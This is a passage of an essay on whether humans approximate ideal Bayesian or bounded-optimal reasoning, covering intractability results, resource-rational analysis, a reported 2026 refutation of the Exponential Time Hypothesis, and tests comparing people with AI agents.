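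One reply is that the sequence that defeats the predictor is contrived. Generating it takes more computation than running the predictor, and people seldom live in worlds where their predictions are simulated and then made false. Evolution may well have fitted human brains to the worlds they do live in. This reply is sensible, but it replaces the assumption that made the theory universal with one about which worlds are likely. A person who does well in all ordinary worlds would be very intelligent by most people's standards, but would be approximating an ideal for those worlds rather than the universal one.

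### When a rough answer is as hard as an exact one

Psychologists who model the mind as Bayesian usually give up universality from the start. Many of their models use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the ones it directly influences, with a table of probabilities for each variable. In the car example, a network might link the battery and the cable to the lights, and all three parts to whether the engine turns. The reasoner observes some variables and looks for the most probable combination of values for the others. This task is far smaller than AIXI's and is computable, but it can still take impossibly long.

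Computer scientists classify such problems by comparing them with others. In 3-SAT, the task is to determine whether the statements in a set can each be made true or false so that they meet a list of conditions, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With 100 statements there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try, but any one of them is easy to check. The class NP consists of problems whose positive answers can be checked in this way in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is true, every NP-hard problem is intractable.

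In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij object when Bayesian psychologists admit that exact inference is intractable and then say that the mind approximates it. Finding the most probable explanation in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest or merely exceeds some fixed threshold. Kwisthout lists similar results for the other kinds of approximation. It is NP-hard to guarantee that even one variable in the best explanation has the correct value, or that an answer is among the best m.

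A simplified version of Kwisthout's proof for rank shows how a rough answer can be as hard to find as an exact one. Suppose a fast method always finds one of the three most probable explanations. We add to the car's network a three-sided die unconnected to the car, and ask for an explanation that includes the die. The best explanation now has three copies, one for each side of the die, each with a probability of 0.31/3, or about 0.103, while each copy of the runner-up has a probability of 0.10. The top three therefore all attribute the problem to the battery and the cable, and whichever one the method returns, the mechanic can ignore the die and read off the exact answer. A fast method for finding one of the top three could thus be used to find the best explanation quickly.

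Closeness in value has a similar weakness. A network can encode a 3-SAT problem so that any explanation that breaks a condition has probability zero. An explanation whose probability is within a fixed ratio of the best must then meet all the conditions, so finding one solves the 3-SAT problem.

Kwisthout and colleagues do not dispute that programmers often find approximate methods fast and effective, but they say this happens on a limited range of networks, and that researchers should find out which. One important property is treewidth, a measure of how tangled the connections are. It is low if the variables fall into small clusters with few links between them, and high if everything affects everything else. If every variable is either observed or relevant to the explanation, the time to find the best explanation grows roughly as c^w × n, where n is the number of variables, c the number of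 values each can take, and w the treewidth. With 1,000 yes-or-no variables, this comes to 32,000 steps for a treewidth of 5 and about 10²¹ for a treewidth of 60.

Restricting the networks to low treewidth makes the problem tractable without approximation, because the answer is still exact. But the restriction also narrows the claim about humans. The claim is no longer that people find the best explanation of what they observe, but that they do so when the variables form a loosely connected network. That may be true, but it needs evidence about how people's beliefs are connected, which a model's good fit to a small laboratory task does not provide.

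Kwisthout and van Rooij say that a modeller should define the approximation, state the restrictions on the inputs, prove that these restrictions make the approximation tractable, and give some reason to think that they hold where people reason well. They try this on a problem in which the best explanation is the one that is most probable in the largest number of possible worlds. Their method samples a few worlds at random and takes a majority vote. It is fast if the network has low treewidth, the variables have few values and most worlds favour the same explanation.

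They expect low treewidth in people because machine-learning researchers keep treewidth low to stop a network from fitting the accidents of its data, and human learners presumably avoid such overfitting too. This is the weakest step in their case, because it infers the structure of people's beliefs from what good learners ought to do. An argument that humans approximate an ideal shouldn't need to assume that they learn well.

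### What Bayesian modellers say in reply

Kwisthout and van Rooij report the usual reply, that critics have misunderstood the models. According to this reply, the models describe the problem the mind faces and were never meant to imply that the mind computes exact probabilities. People instead use rules of thumb, sample, or accept an answer that is good enough.

Sampling can work with surprisingly few draws, and one might be enough when a person has more important things to think about. Suppose a player in the game with the lights believes, correctly, that the next light has a 70 per cent chance of being on the left. If the player imagines one outcome using that probability and guesses it, the score will be 58 per cent, the same as players get by mixing their guesses. This may be one reason why people mix them. Taking the majority of three imagined outcomes raises the score to 61 per cent,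 and the best possible score is 70 per cent.

This example is easy because the player already has the right belief to draw samples from. In a large network, reaching that belief is the hard part, and Kwisthout and van Rooij point out that deciding by a majority vote of samples is still intractable if the network is unrestricted. The reply therefore explains how people could be nearly right on some problems, but not how they could be nearly right on all of them.

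A modeller can fairly reply that intractability concerns the worst cases as problems grow without limit, whereas people face a finite number of problems, many of them easy. But then the theory should specify which problems are easy. It would then be easier to test, because it would predict that people reason well when the parts of a problem are loosely connected and badly when they are densely connected. The claim that people approximate Bayesian inference is hard to test on its own, because a theorist can credit any success to the inference and blame any failure on the approximation.

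Some neuroscientists hope that the brain's design avoids this difficulty. In predictive coding theory, the brain is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and uses the errors to revise its estimate of what is causing its input. The philosopher Andy Clark said a major virtue of this theory is that it makes the Bayesian brain computationally tractable. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012) reply in *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?* that estimating the most probable causes is itself NP-hard in general, so the theory faces the same difficulty unless it restricts the brain's models of the world.

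If those models are simple, quick rules of thumb may find the best explanation, but simple models suit low-level perception better than an understanding of other people. In an example Blokpoel and colleagues discuss, someone sees a man pick up a scalpel and must decide whether he is Dr Jekyll, who means to heal, or Mr Hyde, who means to hurt. The answer could depend on the place, the patient's health, the weather and the man's mood, all of which may affect one another. A rule that changes one detail at a time, and keeps only changes that make the explanation more probable, can easily get stuck before it finds the best explanation. In the car example, it would stop at the faulty pump, because changing the verdict on any one part makes the explanation less probable. The loss there is only 0.01, but in other networks it can be arbitrarily large.

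Blokpoel and colleagues think the brain's models must lie somewhere between the simple and the unrestricted, and suggest that evolution may have given the brain restrictions that suit a world whose patterns are not arbitrarily complex. This is plausible for the same reason that an evolved human preference for simplicity is plausible. They admit that nobody yet knows what the restrictions are.

### Which of these results still hold

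The hardness results depend on unproved assumptions about computation, and these have fared differently. In October 2026 two AI companies refuted one of them.

| Result | Assumption | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No fast method can guarantee closeness in value, structure or rank on all networks | P ≠ NP | Open |
| No fast random method finds the best explanation with a reliably useful chance of success on all networks | NP is not contained in BPP | Unproved, since a proof would also prove P ≠ NP |
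| Low treewidth and few values per variable are enough for finding the most probable explanation fast | None | Proved |
| Low treewidth is necessary for fast approximation in value, structure or rank | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted |

P versus NP was still open at the end of November 2026, according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), which adds that a proof of P = NP might not lead to a method fast enough to use. Bayesian inference on large, tangled networks could therefore remain infeasible for a brain even if P = NP.

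BPP is the class of problems that a random method can solve in polynomial time with a chance of error below a half by a fixed margin. The margin matters because repeating the method and taking the majority answer can then make the error as small as anyone likes. If each run is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 independent runs is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each run is right only 50.01 per cent of the time, the same reliability takes about 100 million runs. Kwisthout reports that BPP is commonly believed to equal P, which would mean that randomness adds nothing essential. If it does equal P, the assumption about random methods is equivalent to P ≠ NP.

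The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Under ETH, the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as cⁿ for some constant c greater than 1, where n is the number of variables. A method that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps would refute ETH without showing that P = NP, because 2^√n still grows faster than any polynomial.

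OpenAI and Anthropic found methods of this intermediate kind in late October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of both as 2^O(n log log n / √log n). As n grows, the exponent becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which refutes ETH. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that both companies also published versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than its paper does, but still refutes ETH. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

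The new methods are no practical help to a brain. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. That number has about 1,800 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

The refutation removes the support for one of Kwisthout's conclusions. He showed that a sufficiently fast general method for approximating explanations in networks of high treewidth, whether in value, structure or rank, would imply that ETH is false. The theorem still holds, but now that ETH has been refuted on other grounds, it no longer rules out such a method. Psychologists can still say that low treewidth would make inference tractable, but they can't cite this theorem to show that if people approximate Bayesian inference quickly, their beliefs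 must have low treewidth.

A weaker version of the conclusion may be recoverable. Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out only methods that take at most 2^(L^c) steps for some fixed c below 1, such as 0.99, where L is the length of the problem. The new algorithms are too slow to refute it. Many older results survive with slightly smaller exponents. For example, for the problem of finding a round trip through all n points of a network drawn without crossing lines, ETH ruled out any method with an exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

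*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) recovers other results from a different assumption, about how hard it is to find k points in a network that are all directly connected to one another. Several of these results are about treewidth, but they concern problems such as colouring a map, not Bayesian inference. Something similar is therefore likely to be true of Bayesian networks, but it would need its own proof.

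Kwisthout had already found that low treewidth is not always necessary. With some further restrictions, a random method can find the best explanation even in a highly tangled network, if that explanation is highly probable. This fits the earlier calculation, in which five draws were enough for a probability of 0.9. So people might reason well about tangled matters when the evidence strongly favors one answer, and badly when it is evenly balanced, as with the battery and the pump.

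### Levy's argument about rationality

Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, argues that psychologists' models would not show that people are rational by Bayesian standards even if the models had all the right restrictions and fit human behaviour perfectly. He is concerned with epistemic rationality, which means believing what the evidence supports, as opposed to choosing good means to one's ends. Philosophers who accept the Bayesian standard require a person's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability and change by Bayes' rule, but the models describe minds that do not meet this requirement.

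Levy's main example is intuitive physics. People who look at a tower of toy bricks can judge whether it will fall. Early research stressed how often these judgements are wrong. On a newer, more favourable theory, people estimate the bricks' weights and positions, allow for errors in what they see, and simulate what would happen under Newton's laws. The best-known model of this kind uses a simplified physics simulator and assumes that people run it only a few times, far fewer than a physicist would accept. Its designers estimated between three and seven runs.

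The same people commit the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment that Levy cites, participants judged that a tower was more likely to fall with its red bricks landing in front of the blue ones than to fall at all. Supporters of the theory proposed that this happens because people sometimes simulate only part of the scene to save effort.

A small number of simulations can produce the conjunction fallacy even if each one is perfect. Suppose a tower has a 60 per cent chance of falling, and a 50 per cent chance of falling with the red bricks in front. Someone who runs five simulations to estimate the first chance and five new ones to estimate the second will judge the second more likely about 26 per cent of the time. With a thousand simulations for each, this would almost never happen, because the estimates get closer to the true chances as the number of simulations grows. Reusing the same five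 simulations for both questions would also avoid the error, since every simulation in which the tower falls with the red bricks in front is one in which it falls.

Levy objects to the response that people are at least approximately rational. He argues that a method is properly called approximate when someone deliberately uses it as a less demanding way to solve a problem, or when it comes very close to the right answer under stated conditions. A physicist who runs a million simulations of the planets' orbits usually meets both criteria. People looking at bricks seldom choose their method deliberately, and a handful of simulations does not come very close to the right answer. Levy suspects that modellers have confused the claim that a model of the mind contains a technique statisticians use to approximate Bayes' rule with the claim that the mind itself approximates Bayes' rule. The first does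 not imply the second, because the technique was called an approximation under conditions that the mind does not meet.

Levy is right that a method does not gain a technique's guarantees by borrowing its name. But a more careful defence is still possible, because a mind can come close to the right answer on some problems with very few samples. In the game with the lights, a player who takes three draws loses only 9 of the 70 percentage points that the best strategy earns. If psychologists could state such a figure for a wide range of ordinary problems, "approximately rational" would have a definite meaning on those problems, whether or not anyone chose the method deliberately. It would be a claim about the value a person obtains, though, and that person could still hold contradictory beliefs, which are what Levy's philosophers object to.

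That difference matters for universal artificial intelligence, which scores agents by their rewards, so a mistaken belief lowers an agent's score only if acting on it loses reward. Levy's argument therefore counts directly against the claim that people update their beliefs as AIXI does, but only indirectly against the claim that they score well.

The other response Levy considers is to change the norm, so that a rational mind is one that makes the best use of its limited time and computing power. He accepts that this may be a fruitful way to study the mind, but says it replaces the question of what the evidence supports with the question of what is worth working out. He would keep the exact standard as well, partly because scientists need it when they weigh evidence more carefully than everyday life allows.

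## Standards that count the cost of thinking

A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game will choose the best move, but under tournament rules it will run out of time long before it finishes searching. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian use chess to argue that perfect rationality is the wrong standard for artificial intelligence, because no program can meet it except in trivial environments. They would judge an agent against the best performance its hardware allows. Levy considers the same change of standard for people.

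### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian start from the usual standard. An agent's value is its average success over the environments it might meet:

V(f) = Σ p(μ) · V(f, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set.

Here f is a policy, p(μ) is the probability of meeting μ, and V(f, μ) is how well the policy does there. A perfectly rational agent follows the policy with the highest value of all. A bounded-optimal agent only has to run the best program available to it:

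l* = the program l that maximises V(Agent(l, M)), among all programs that machine M can run.

Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results from running program l on machine M, including delays. If the program is still computing when its time runs out, it loses the game. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ (about 67 million) bits, so it can hold at most 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Nobody could search through them all, but the number is finite, so at least one of them has the best average result against a given group of opponents. So some program always meets the standard, even if nobody knows which one.

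Russell and Subramanian compare programs rather than trains of thought, because deciding what to think about also takes time. A player could use up all the available time deciding which moves to analyze.

They prove what the best program is in some simple cases. Suppose a machine that sorts letters can use any of several procedures for reading an address, and each second of delay lowers its score by c. A procedure with quality q that takes t seconds scores q − c·t, and the best program runs only the procedure with the highest score. Say a quick procedure has a quality of 0.80 and takes 1 second, while a careful one has a quality of 0.95 and takes 4. If c is 0.06, the quick procedure scores 0.74 and the careful one 0.71. On a machine twice as fast, the quick procedure scores 0.77 and the careful one 0.83. Whether a hasty reading is a mistake therefore depends on the machine's speed.

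### The price of a sample

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this idea to the human brain. For a single decision, their standard is

h* = the heuristic h that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h].

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for reaching a decision, and the formula compares only those that the brain can carry out. E is an average over what might happen, u is the value of the result, and the cost is what the person could have gained by spending the same time and attention on something else. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions, and that people do not solve this equation in their heads.

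The cost of thinking matters to a player in the game with the lights who imagines a few outcomes and guesses the one that comes up most often. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) gives the chance of a correct guess as qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), where p is the probability of the likelier side, here 0.7, and q is the probability that most of the imagined outcomes, or samples, favour that side. For one sample q is 0.7, and for three it is 0.784. If a correct guess is worth 1, subtracting a cost for each sample gives the following results.

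| Samples | Accuracy | Value at a cost of 0.02 each | Value at a cost of 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.6136 | 0.5536 | 0.5836 |
| 5 | 0.6348 | 0.5348 | 0.5848 |
| 7 | 0.6496 | 0.5096 | 0.5796 |

At a cost of 0.02, one sample is best. At 0.01, three are better than one, and five are slightly better than three. An even number is never best, because a second sample either agrees with the first or produces a tie.

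Vul and colleagues derive the cost of thinking from the time it takes. Suppose a sample takes one second, a correct guess wins $1 and a wrong one loses $1, and the probability of the more likely side is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. One sample then wins an average of 33 cents a decision, and three win 40 cents. If acting on a decision takes five seconds, one sample earns 5.6 cents a second and three earn 5.0, so a player can earn more by making many hasty decisions than by making fewer careful ones. If acting takes twenty seconds, three samples earn more than one, because the extra thinking adds little to the total time. Vul and colleagues find that with these payoffs, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling.

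### Fitting the cost to the behaviour

In that calculation the cost is measured by a clock. But psychologists often don't know what a moment's thought costs someone, so they estimate it from behaviour. Taking one sample is the best choice at any cost between 0.0168 and 0.08, taking three is best between 0.0106 and 0.0168, and taking five is best between 0.0074 and 0.0106. Every odd number of samples has such a range, so a psychologist who is free to choose the cost can show that almost any player is optimal, much as a theorist who is free to choose the reference machine can make any policy optimal for AIXI.

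A fitted cost becomes informative when we use it to predict other behavior. Suppose the prize is now ten times as large for the player who took one sample, and each sample still costs the same. The cost is now between 0.00168 and 0.008 of the prize, so the player should take at least five samples. A player who still takes only one is not making the best use of limited resources, whatever the original cost was. Lieder and Griffiths cite studies in which people chose the more likely option more often as the money at stake increased. This matches the predicted direction of the change, though not necessarily its size.

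Lieder and Griffiths's method allows the modeller to change the assumed cost of thinking. The modeller describes the problem, assumes some mental operations and their costs, works out the best heuristic and compares it with what people do. If the two differ substantially, the modeller revises the description or the assumed limits and tries again. Lieder and Griffiths call this a "double-edged sword", because a careless modeller could invent a limit to excuse irrational behaviour. They say modellers should measure limits independently where they can, and should otherwise judge a model by its predictions about behaviour it was not designed to fit. The modeller may also stop revising while a mismatch remains if the assumed limits are realistic, so the method can still find that people fall short of the best heuristic.

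*What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023) shows how tempting the revision is. In an experiment where planning had little benefit, people learned to plan even less than the resource-rational strategy prescribes. The paper concludes that they experience "an additional cost" that the models leave out. Planning may be tedious as well as slow, but the result is equally consistent with people planning too little. Researchers could try to distinguish the two explanations by estimating the extra cost in this task and using it to predict how much the same people will plan in another.

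### An experiment that charged for planning

Another way to avoid circularity is to set the cost of thinking in advance. In *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2022), people guided a spider through a maze of circles, each of which hid a gain or a loss. Before choosing a route, they could click on a circle to reveal its value, but they paid for each click. The number of clicks showed how much they planned.

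He and colleagues varied the cost of a click and the stakes separately. A click cost either 1 point or 5, and each point was worth 0.2 cents. The hidden values were −1,000, −100, −50, 50 and 100 in the high-stakes mazes, and ranged from −6 to 6 in the low-stakes mazes. The researchers recruited 208 people, assigned 52 to each of the four combinations, and gave each person 35 mazes.

| Stakes | Price of a click | Average clicks per maze | Trend over the 35 mazes |
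|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 5.69 | Rising |
| High | 5 | 5.58 | Rising |
| Low | 1 | 2.59 | Falling |
| Low | 5 | 0.64 | Falling |

People planned more when the stakes were high, and the price of a click clearly affected how much they planned only when the stakes were low. This is sensible, because a player who might lose 1,000 points should check the route whether a click costs 1 point or 5.

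In the low-stakes maze, at the higher charge of 5 points per click, the best number of clicks is exactly zero for a player who knows the range of values. The six possible values (−6, −4, −2, 2, 4 and 6) average zero. At best, a player who reveals one can pass through it if it is positive and avoid it if it is negative, which gains (2 + 4 + 6)/6, or 2 points, on average. Making several clicks can't raise the average gain per click above 2 points, so clicking loses points on average. The observed average of 0.64 clicks is close to zero, and some early clicks may have been worthwhile as a way of learning the range.

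He and colleagues excluded 15 people who never clicked, reasoning that they had done no planning. But never clicking was almost perfect play in the low-stakes maze at the higher price, so excluding anyone from that group may have made the group look less rational than it was.

The experiment, whose prices were not fitted to people's behaviour, is good evidence that people adjust their planning in the right direction. It is weaker evidence that they plan optimally, because many other theories also predict that people will look more carefully when looking is more worthwhile. Lieder and Griffiths report a more demanding comparison, in which people's planning achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, although only about 55 per cent of their planning operations matched the optimal strategy. This suggests that many strategies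 were nearly as good as the best one.

People also depart from the standard in ways that a higher cost of thinking can't explain. When judging whether more dots are moving left or right, for instance, they gather more evidence than would earn them the most in the time available. Assuming a higher cost of thinking would only widen the gap. A modeller could still explain the behaviour by assuming that people dislike making mistakes, but that changes the goal the model gives them rather than the cost of thinking.

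The most impressive evidence in Lieder and Griffiths's review is a strategy that researchers derived before they knew that anyone used it, so they could not have fitted their model to the result. People chose between gambles whose payoffs they could reveal by clicking. A computer searched for the best strategy when stakes are low and one outcome is much more probable than the others. It found a rule that nobody had proposed, which is to check each gamble's payoff for the most probable outcome and take the first gamble that pays enough. In a later experiment, people used this rule in just the kind of problem for which it is best.

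### Which limits count

In a commentary printed with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that the method doesn't restrict what counts as a limit. A model of decisions may assume that people have little time, a model of memory that they have little storage, and a model of reasoning that they can consider only a few variables. Bates and his colleagues warn that this freedom leads to overfitting and "just-so" explanations. They prefer to use one kind of limit everywhere, the number of bits that a mental process can transmit. That makes models easier to compare, but someone still has to measure the capacity of each process, and a modeller who estimates it from the behaviour being explained is again choosing a limit to fit that behaviour.

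The choice of mental operations raises a similar problem. Lieder and Griffiths suggest, as an example, that the operations available to the brain include counting and recalling memories but not applying Bayes' theorem. Yet people can learn to apply the theorem with a pencil, and some can do easy cases in their heads. If the modeller leaves it out of the available operations, failing to use it can't count as a mistake. At the extreme, a modeller could say that a person's brain can run only the program it is running. Everyone would then be bounded-optimal, including someone who always guesses the less likely side.

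An assumed limit meets the criterion for a harmless circle only if there is evidence that could have shown it to be wrong. Memory tests, reaction times and measurements of neurons' energy use can provide such evidence. Lieder and Griffiths agree that people count as resource-rational only if they are optimal under their actual limits, not just hypothetical ones. They admit that those limits are hard to measure and that this makes their models hard to refute in practice.

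Lieder and Griffiths are not entirely clear about whether they are proposing a norm. They describe resource rationality at one point as a device for building models rather than a new standard for judging people. Elsewhere they call it a more realistic normative standard and suggest redefining a cognitive bias as a violation of it. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that the method sometimes turns into the claim that people really are resource-rational, and wants to keep the method and the claim completely separate. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, finds the method convincing but not the norm. In their reply to the commentaries, Lieder and Griffiths present their approach as an advance in method.

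The distinction matters because a method can be useful even if its assumption is often false. A detective may begin by assuming that every suspect had a reason for what they did, since this suggests where to look. But solving many cases this way doesn't show that every suspect acted for good reasons.

### Learning the standard instead of deriving it

Working out the best heuristic by hand is feasible only for simple problems. Another approach, called meta-learning, is to train a neural network on many related problems until it learns new ones well. For example, a programmer could generate thousands of coins with different biases, show the network ten tosses of each, and adjust it whenever it predicts the next toss badly. If every bias is equally likely, a Bayesian who has seen seven heads in ten tosses puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 8/12, or about 67 per cent. With enough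 training, the network should give nearly the same answer, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) proposes a research programme based on such models. It argues that they can replace Bayesian models in explaining behaviour as a rational response to a problem, because they can implement Bayesian inference. They can also cover some cases that Bayesian models can't, and researchers can limit their resources. In the coin example, a programmer could give the network too little memory to hold an exact count of heads and tails. Training would then push the network towards the best predictions possible with that memory, so the programmer would not have to list the available heuristics or specify how much computation each one uses.

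The result is an approximate bounded norm, because training may stop at a good solution that isn't the best. A person who differs from the network could therefore be doing better. The modeller must also choose the network's size and the problems it is trained on. If a network of one size doesn't behave like people, another size might, but adjusting the size until the network matches people is circular in the same way as adjusting the cost. This danger is greater if meta-learned models can reproduce whatever Bayesian models can, as the paper argues, because a more flexible kind of model is harder to refute. It would be much better evidence if a researcher fixed the network using one set of problems and then compared it with people solving another set.

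### Whether the standard is still general

Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. On his account, an intelligent system is finite, has to respond in real time, and must be open to problems that nobody prepared it for. By this definition, a pocket calculator isn't intelligent, because it has all the knowledge and resources it needs for its sums. Neither is AIXI, which lacks knowledge of its environment but has unlimited computing power.

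Wang's definition excludes the agent with the highest universal intelligence for having too much computing power. This can seem perverse, but Wang reasonably replies that every real agent in an open world will eventually meet problems that exceed its resources. The definition therefore excludes no real agent merely for being powerful. But it sets no standard for how well an agent must adapt, so we can't use it alone to measure how far people fall short of the best they could do.

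Bounded optimality sets such a standard, but an agent can meet it without being intelligent. A thermostat whose circuits can run only four programs is bounded-optimal if it runs the best of the four. If people achieve 86 per cent of what their brains allow, the thermostat meets the standard better than they do. The standard measures how well an agent uses its resources, whereas people who call humans generally intelligent usually mean that humans can do a great deal.

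The two kinds of standard can be combined. Russell and Subramanian's average has the same form as Legg and Hutter's measure, so a theorist could use universal intelligence as the value to maximise and consider only the programs that a human brain can run. Suppose AIXI scores 0.8 on the measure, the best program for a human brain scores 0.5, and a particular person scores 0.4. That person achieves 80 per cent of what the brain allows and half of what AIXI achieves. The thermostat would achieve 100 per cent of what its circuits allow, but its score would be almost zero. The combined standard would still have the problem of choosing a reference machine. It would also need a rule about time, because Legg and Hutter's environments wait for the agent to act. Russell and Subramanian's rule, which counts a delay as doing nothing, would meet that need.

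It is hard to say what hardware a human has, because someone with a notebook can use strategies that are impossible from memory, and someone with a computer can use many more. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) offers a framework for modelling agents that choose how much of a costly mental resource to use, which is closer to the position of a person deciding whether to fetch a calculator. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which borrows its idea of optimality from computational complexity theory. Complexity theorists usually ignore constant factors in running time, so such a standard depends less on the exact speed of the machine. But a factor of two can matter to a person, such as a chess player with half as much time on the clock.

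Bounded optimality is general in that it applies to any machine, but the best way for one machine to think may be bad for another. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) argues that limited resources explain both why people make so many errors and why they can solve so many problems with so little computation. If that is right, an agent with different limits should often think differently. In the earlier example, a person who needs a second for each sample and five seconds to act should decide after one sample. A computer that draws a thousand samples a second should take many more before it acts, so copying the person would be a mistake even if the person had chosen perfectly.

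## What tests given to both humans and machines have shown

Nobody can compute an agent's universal intelligence, but researchers can estimate it by running the agent in a sample of environments. They can also give people and programs the same tasks and compare the scores.

Legg and Veness generated environment programs at random to compute their estimate, the algorithmic intelligence quotient (AIQ). Random symbols produce short programs far more often than long ones, so the sampling itself supplies the weights. If each symbol is a bit, any particular 10-bit program has a 1/1024 chance of coming up, which is the weight the measure gives to an environment with a 10-bit description. A simple average of an agent's rewards over the sample therefore estimates the weighted sum. In 1,000 draws from the earlier toy example, environment A would come up about 500 times and environment C about 125 times.

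Legg and Veness tested only programs, and their test would be hard to give to people. If a person's reward varied between environments with a standard deviation of 0.3, estimating their average reward with a standard error of 0.01 would take 900 environments, or 75 hours at five minutes each.

### Twenty people and a table of numbers

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues made the test short enough for people. They recruited 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers, aged 20 to 50, from a university department and gave each seven small worlds to explore in about 20 minutes.

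Each world is a set of cells with connections between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, move from cell to cell, each repeating the same fixed sequence of moves. Good leaves rewards where it goes and Evil leaves penalties, on a scale from −1 to 1. The player also moves one step at a time and has to work out which character is which and where Good will go next. A player who moves at random can expect to score zero. The smallest world has 3 cells and lasts 20 moves, and the largest has 9 cells and lasts 80. Neutral symbols represent the characters, because people would have recognized a skull and crossbones as Evil but a program would not.

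The program used Q-learning, a standard method from the 1980s. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation, and adjusts the estimate a little after each reward. The program averaged 0.259 and people averaged 0.237 on the same worlds, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the study was small, and its published statistics are compatible with people scoring anywhere from about 0.05 higher than the program to about 0.09 lower.

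The program had an advantage because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of its two settings on practice worlds and kept the best, while the people had no such preparation. But the people could carry lessons from one world to the next, and the program started afresh each time.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that their test was probably not general enough. They mainly blamed the way it selects environments, because favouring simple ones produces mostly simple patterns and leaves almost no room for rich interaction. They wanted more weight on environments where an agent has to build on what it has learned, deal with other agents and cope with surroundings that react to it. In a later paper, *On the universality of cognitive tests*, two of them, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), wrote that the prototype "does not measure intelligence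 properly" and listed possible reasons, including the low complexity of the patterns and the absence of noise and social behaviour.

### What the tie counts against

The tie between people and machines does not refute the theory of universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure covers every computable environment, whereas the test used a tiny, unusual sample in which the agents called Good and Evil do not react to the player. The theory also never implied that people would win, as Legg and Hutter recognised.

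The case against the test depends on already knowing that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. This is the modest form of the human benchmark, which requires only that a test rank people and programs sensibly. It is reasonable here because plenty of independent evidence supports the ranking. For example, the participants could read the instructions, which a program with a small table of values could not do. But if the designers now add social tasks until people score higher, they can't cite the new ranking as a discovery.

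I think the result also reflects a human limitation. Some participants' patterns were just long strings of arbitrary moves, and people considered the most complex ones very difficult. A computer can store and repeat such a string easily. As with mental arithmetic, people have trouble with a task that needs very little computation. Anyone who thinks such tasks deserve most of the weight should accept that people are less impressive than they seem. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues would instead change the weights, and we can't settle that disagreement from the scores.

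Tests designed for people can also overstate a machine's intelligence. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that in 2003 Dowe and Pritika Sanghi wrote a very small program that scored relatively well on many IQ tests, though nobody considered it intelligent.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why the same score is evidence of general ability in a person but not in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A program may play well because its programmers wrote the skill into it or gave it practically unlimited practice.

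### A test that starts from innate human knowledge

Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. If two people speak equally good Italian after a year of lessons, but only one already knew Spanish, the other learned more efficiently.

A fair comparison between people and machines needs tasks that depend on the same prior knowledge. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to rely only on knowledge as close as possible to what humans have innately. This includes the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes, that shapes have insides and outsides, and that some things pursue goals. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid.

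Innate human knowledge plays much the same role in ARC as the reference machine does in Legg and Hutter's measure. A puzzle about filling the inside of a shape is simple for a mind that starts with the idea of an inside, but might need a long description for one that doesn't. Chollet accepts this and claims only that ARC measures a "human-like" form of general intelligence. A high human score on ARC is therefore poor evidence that human intelligence is general beyond the kinds of problem that suit people's innate knowledge.

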